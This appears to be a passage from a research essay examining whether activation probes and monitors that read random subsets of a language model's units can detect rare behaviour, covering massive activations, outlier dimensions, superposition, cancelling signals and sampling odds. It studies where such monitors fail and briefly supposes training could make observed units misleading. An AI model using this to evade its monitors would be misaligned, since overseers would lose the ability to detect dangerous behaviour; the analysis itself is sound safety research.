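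Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. That is fair for short prompts, but it is weak reassurance, because information can be present and still be hard to extract. Anyone with the weights can also compute every activation from the text itself, which takes about 2 bytes per token. A reader who knows the 8,192 numbers can compute the next token's probabilities, but still has to learn from examples which values go with a lie or a dangerous request.

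### Low rank over whole continuations

The matrix W also has only 8,192 rows, so the scores for any collection of prompts lie in a space of at most 8,192 dimensions. Each prompt has about 128,000 scores. This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, applies to the scores for a single next token.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for similar structure over longer stretches of text. They built a table in which each row is the beginning of a text and each column pairs a possible continuation with one candidate for the next token. Each entry is the score the model gives the candidate after reading the beginning and the continuation. They used up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations.

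A table has low rank if all its rows can be reproduced by adding together a few patterns in different amounts. The strength of the i-th pattern fell roughly as i^(−α), with α about 0.54 for a model with 7 billion parameters. The squared strengths add up to a finite total only when α is above 1/2. In that case, a fixed number of patterns is enough for any chosen average accuracy, however large the table becomes, whereas below 1/2 the number has to grow with the table. A smaller model from the same family had an α of 0.37 before training, so the low-rank structure comes from training.

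A fixed number of patterns can still be very large. If the power law held exactly in an unlimited table, reducing the squared error to a tenth of the total would take about 40 trillion patterns with α at 0.536 and about 57,000 with α at 0.6.

The practical results are more encouraging. Golowich and colleagues expressed a target prompt as a weighted combination of unrelated prompts, some of them random strings of tokens. They generated 15-token continuations of the target by combining the model's scores for the other prompts. These continuations matched the model's real predictions more closely than an earlier training checkpoint did.

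They also prove that if the rank were exactly d, a running summary of d numbers would be enough to predict all the remaining text. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops this idea further. However, the d numbers summarize the model's outputs and are not the values of d units. As with principal component analysis, a short summary may exist even when no small set of units contains it.

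### A window that contains a sum

Reading one layer of a transformer is window sampling. In a brain, the neurons outside a window may behave differently from those inside it. A transformer layer is a less restrictive window, because the residual stream at block i is the sum of the starting vectors and the outputs of every earlier block.

However, the terms of a sum can cancel. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, Sun and colleagues found that the fourth block adds extremely large values to a few coordinates at certain tokens. These values stay in the residual stream until the 62nd block adds values of about the same size and opposite sign, so an observer who reads only the last layer sees almost no trace of them.

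A window at layer 31 of 80 also cannot show what the later layers compute. By the argument from the weights, layer 31 determines their results, but a linear probe can't carry out the remaining 49 layers of calculation. If the model only computes at layer 60 that a request is dangerous, a linear probe at layer 31 may miss the danger even though layer 31 contains all the information needed to detect it.

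The owner of a model, unlike a neuroscientist with electrodes, could sample units at random from every layer. Levina and colleagues describe random subsampling as particularly suitable for collective properties that should affect every unit, such as the tendency of activity to spread, but much of what a monitor is meant to detect may affect only some units.

### Units of very different sizes

Random sampling also works best when no single unit matters much more than the others, but in the residual stream of most language models, some units matter far more than the rest.

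A massive activation is a value that exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median size of the values in the same token's vector. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 recent open models on about 19.5 million tokens of text and found massive activations in 20 of them. The table gives the peak for five models.

| Model | Largest value | Median size in the same vector | Ratio |
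|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | about 22,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | about 7,200 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | about 5,600 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | about 2,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | about 280 |

Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, one of which is 5,600 times as large as each of the others. That coordinate accounts for 99.99 per cent of the vector's squared length. Suppose an observer estimates the squared length by summing the squares of a random fifth of the coordinates and multiplying by five. The estimate will be about five times too large if the sample includes the large coordinate, and almost zero otherwise. Although these estimates average to the correct value, no single one is close to it. This vector would score almost 1 on Gao and colleagues' measure of sparseness, on which the monkey recordings scored about a third.

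Massive activations are easier to deal with than this suggests, because they occur in predictable places. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds them in fixed coordinates, at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. Sun and colleagues find that they stay nearly constant from text to text, so they carry little information about a text's content. An observer can leave out those tokens or rescale each coordinate by its usual variation. But rescaling changes the distances between activations, so the observer measures a different geometry from that of the raw activations.

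If the observer does neither, variance-based measures become misleading. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two principal components can account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in layers with very large activations. In models whose activations grow gradually, it takes hundreds to account for as much. Suppose one direction has 90 per cent of the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then about 1.2, which would wrongly suggest that a handful of units is enough.

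Outlier dimensions are a related problem that affects most tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for coordinates of the last layer whose typical value ranks among the most extreme 1 per cent. Eight models each had 4 to 38 of these, out of roughly 3,600 to 5,100 coordinates. The researchers then had the models predict the next token in 50,000 passages from Wikipedia.

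| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy with all coordinates | Accuracy without the outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In most of the models, the outliers raise the scores of very common tokens such as "the". A random fifth of Llama 3 8B's coordinates would include two or three of its 12 outliers on average, and would miss all of them about 7 per cent of the time. Two random samples of the same size could therefore give quite different estimates of how the model chooses common words.

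It is unclear whether future models will have such unequal units. Sun and colleagues found that changing how a model normalises its activations can suppress the massive ones without making the model worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the massive activations reappeared inside that channel. The two experiments changed different parts of the design, so both results could be right. An observer should therefore measure the inequality in each model before relying on a random sample.

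### Features that share units

The reaching theory requires activity to be distributed across units, and superposition is a reason to expect this in a language model. A 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this works if few features are active at once, because they then interfere rarely and only slightly.

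When features are in superposition, an observer who reads only some of the coordinates estimates their strengths less accurately. Suppose each feature points in a random direction, 100 other features of equal strength are active, and the observer estimates one feature's strength by projecting the activations onto its direction. With 4,096 coordinates, interference from the other features gives a typical error of √(100/4,096), or about 16 per cent. With a random fifth of the coordinates, the error rises to √(100/819), or about 35 per cent. The observer can still detect the feature, but can no longer detect small differences in its strength.

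*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Even if it is correct, features may not be spread evenly over every kind of unit, and there is good evidence that some computations are concentrated in a few feed-forward units.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They ranked the feed-forward units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked, and replaced the others' activations with their averages. About 200 units, counting the same unit at two token positions as two, were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. When they applied a similar analysis to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which the model adds to the residual stream,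 they needed about 100 times as many coordinates.

The same computation can therefore be sparse in one kind of unit and distributed in another. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the feed-forward block treating each of its units separately, which encourages features to line up with single units. The block's outputs are mixtures of those units. A random sample of residual-stream coordinates comes closer to meeting the condition than one of feed-forward units, provided the observer handles the outliers.

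The evidence from other behaviours is mixed, so an observer cannot know in advance whether a behaviour depends on a few units or many. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a model's ability to predict its own success to a small subset of units, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for such groups on a larger scale. *From Text to Space* (2025) found 286 units in Llama 3.1 8B that encoded whether an action in a navigation task was correct, but concluded that they were only a minor part of the model's spatial system. Most of the spatial information seemed to be widely distributed.

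### Avalanches without silence

Subsampling scaling needs avalanches that begin and end in silence, and the multistep estimator needs activity whose statistics stay the same over time. Both are hard to find in a transformer.

The nearest attempt used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs with 8 to 128 units to classify film reviews. They counted a unit as active when its value differed from its average by more than a threshold, and defined an avalanche as a run of tokens during which at least one unit was active. Avalanche sizes followed a power law only in the smallest networks, and its slope changed with the threshold. The multistep estimate of m was close to 0.9 for the smallest networks and lower for the larger ones.

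This definition of an avalanche does not work in wide networks. If each unit is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then 8 units are all silent at 66 per cent of tokens, and 128 units at 0.14 per cent. A set of 8,192 units would effectively never be silent all at once, so the whole text would be one avalanche. A researcher could raise the threshold until silences appeared, but the slope would then depend on the threshold chosen.

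The multistep estimator doesn't need silences, but correlations in the input can distort its estimate. Every new token drives the network, and a text tends to stay on one topic for a while, so activity would be correlated over time even if no unit influenced another. In brain recordings, a slowly changing stimulus makes the estimate of m too high for the same reason. Ren and Feng also had to assume a different m for each review to explain the long-lasting correlations they found. They suggest applying the measure to transformers in future work.

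Another option is to follow activity across layers instead of tokens. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) does this for simple networks with 300 layers and defines an avalanche's duration as the number of layers in which the signal stays stronger than the input. In an 80-layer transformer, durations could only range from 1 to 80, too narrow a range to establish a power law. Also, the size of such an avalanche is a total signal strength rather than a count of spikes, so the formula for missing spikes doesn't apply directly.

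### The complexity of open-ended text

The neural task complexity (NTC) of a monkey's reaches is small because the reaches have only two parameters, time and direction, and each covers only a few correlation lengths. Text can vary in many more ways, including topic, language, tone and the writer's intentions, and each independent property multiplies the NTC.

The required number of neurons depends on the NTC only through its logarithm, but it depends directly on the number of parameters, K. The table assumes that each property multiplies the NTC by 4, slightly more than either parameter contributed in the reaching task. It uses Gao and colleagues' fitted rule with an accepted distortion of 0.2.

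| Independent properties (K) | NTC | Units by the fitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | about 240 |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 1,200 |
| 40 | about 10²⁴ | about 4,900 |
| 100 | about 10⁶⁰ | about 12,200 |

With 100 properties, the rule calls for more coordinates than Llama-3.3-70B's residual stream has, so a random sample of the stream's coordinates would not be enough. The upper limit on dimensionality also becomes useless, because an NTC of 10⁶⁰ far exceeds the number of units in any network. These figures extrapolate from a rule that researchers fitted to simple simulated surfaces, and K for ordinary text is unknown. Tsukagoshi and Sasano's estimates for text embeddings, between 11 and 38 dimensions, suggest that K might be in the tens for a single task.

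Transformers also may not meet the smoothness condition, which is that small changes in the task produce small changes in activity. Reaching one degree further to the left produces almost the same neural activity, but adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning, so a small change in the text may produce a large change in the activations. The theory is more plausible for a model with a narrow range of inputs, such as one that only sorts customer complaints, than for a public chatbot, whose inputs are not restricted in this way.

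### Signals on a few units

The conditions matter most for rare behaviour. Suppose the only sign of some behaviour is on s units, and an observer reads a random fraction f of all the units. Each of the s units escapes the sample with probability 1 − f, so the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − f)^s

| Fraction read (f) | Signal on 1 unit | 10 units | 50 units | 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
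| 1% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 0.001% | practically zero |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | practically zero | practically zero |

When only a few units carry a signal, the chance of detecting it depends on the fraction of units sampled, whereas estimates of averages and of the geometry of activity depend mostly on the number sampled. If ten units carry the signal, a random sample of 1,000 units misses all ten 11 per cent of the time in a network of 5,000 units and 90 per cent of the time in a network of 100,000.

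The formula is optimistic because it counts a signal as detected if the sample includes even one of its units. Subject–verb agreement involved about 200 feed-forward units, so a random 1 per cent sample would contain two of them on average. Those two may also respond to many other things, so the observer could still miss the signal. If a network repeats information across a whole layer, as Nanda and colleagues found for common image categories, s is very large and almost any sample is enough.

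A probe that reads all of one layer's residual stream does not have this problem within the layer, because f is 1 there. It can still miss a signal that a later layer adds, or one that has already cancelled out.

High average accuracy does not help much with rare behaviour. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000 and shifts one coordinate by ten times its usual standard deviation, which would make it very easy to see. Across all conversations, the shift adds only 1 per cent to that coordinate's variance. In a layer of 4,096 coordinates with equal variances, it accounts for about 0.0002 per cent of the total. An observer could compress the layer, preserve 99.99 per cent of the variance and lose the signal entirely.

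The same applies to accuracy, since a monitor that never raises an alarm would be correct in 99.99 per cent of these conversations. It also applies to the low-rank results. Golowich and colleagues average the error over many texts, so an approximation could have a very low average error and still be completely wrong about the one prompt in 10,000 that matters.

Gao and colleagues' distortion is a stricter measure because it describes the worst pair of activity patterns instead of the average pair. But it covers only patterns on the surface that the task produces, and a behaviour that never occurred during data collection may have a pattern off that surface.

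Random sampling theory also assumes that the network was not adapted to the observer's choice of units. Training could violate this assumption by making the observed units misleading.

### The missing direct test

Nobody appears to have tested these scaling laws on a large language model by reading random subsets of its units. Chun and colleagues came closest with Llama 3, but they varied only the number of sentences, so their correction for unobserved units remains untested in language models.

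The nearest evidence on geometry comes from image classifiers. Nanda and colleagues compared random subsets of a layer with the whole layer using centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two geometries match. In a ResNet50 trained to resist misleading changes to its images, a random tenth of the units scored above 0.9. This result is encouraging, but a few strong directions can dominate the score, and the inputs were photographs from standard datasets.

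A direct test would be fairly easy with an open model. Researchers could write texts that vary in two known ways, then in three or more, measure the distortion for random subsets of units of different sizes, and check whether the number of units needed grows as the theory predicts. They would have to run the test with and without the outlier dimensions, and separately for residual-stream coordinates and feed-forward units, because the results could easily differ between the two kinds of unit.
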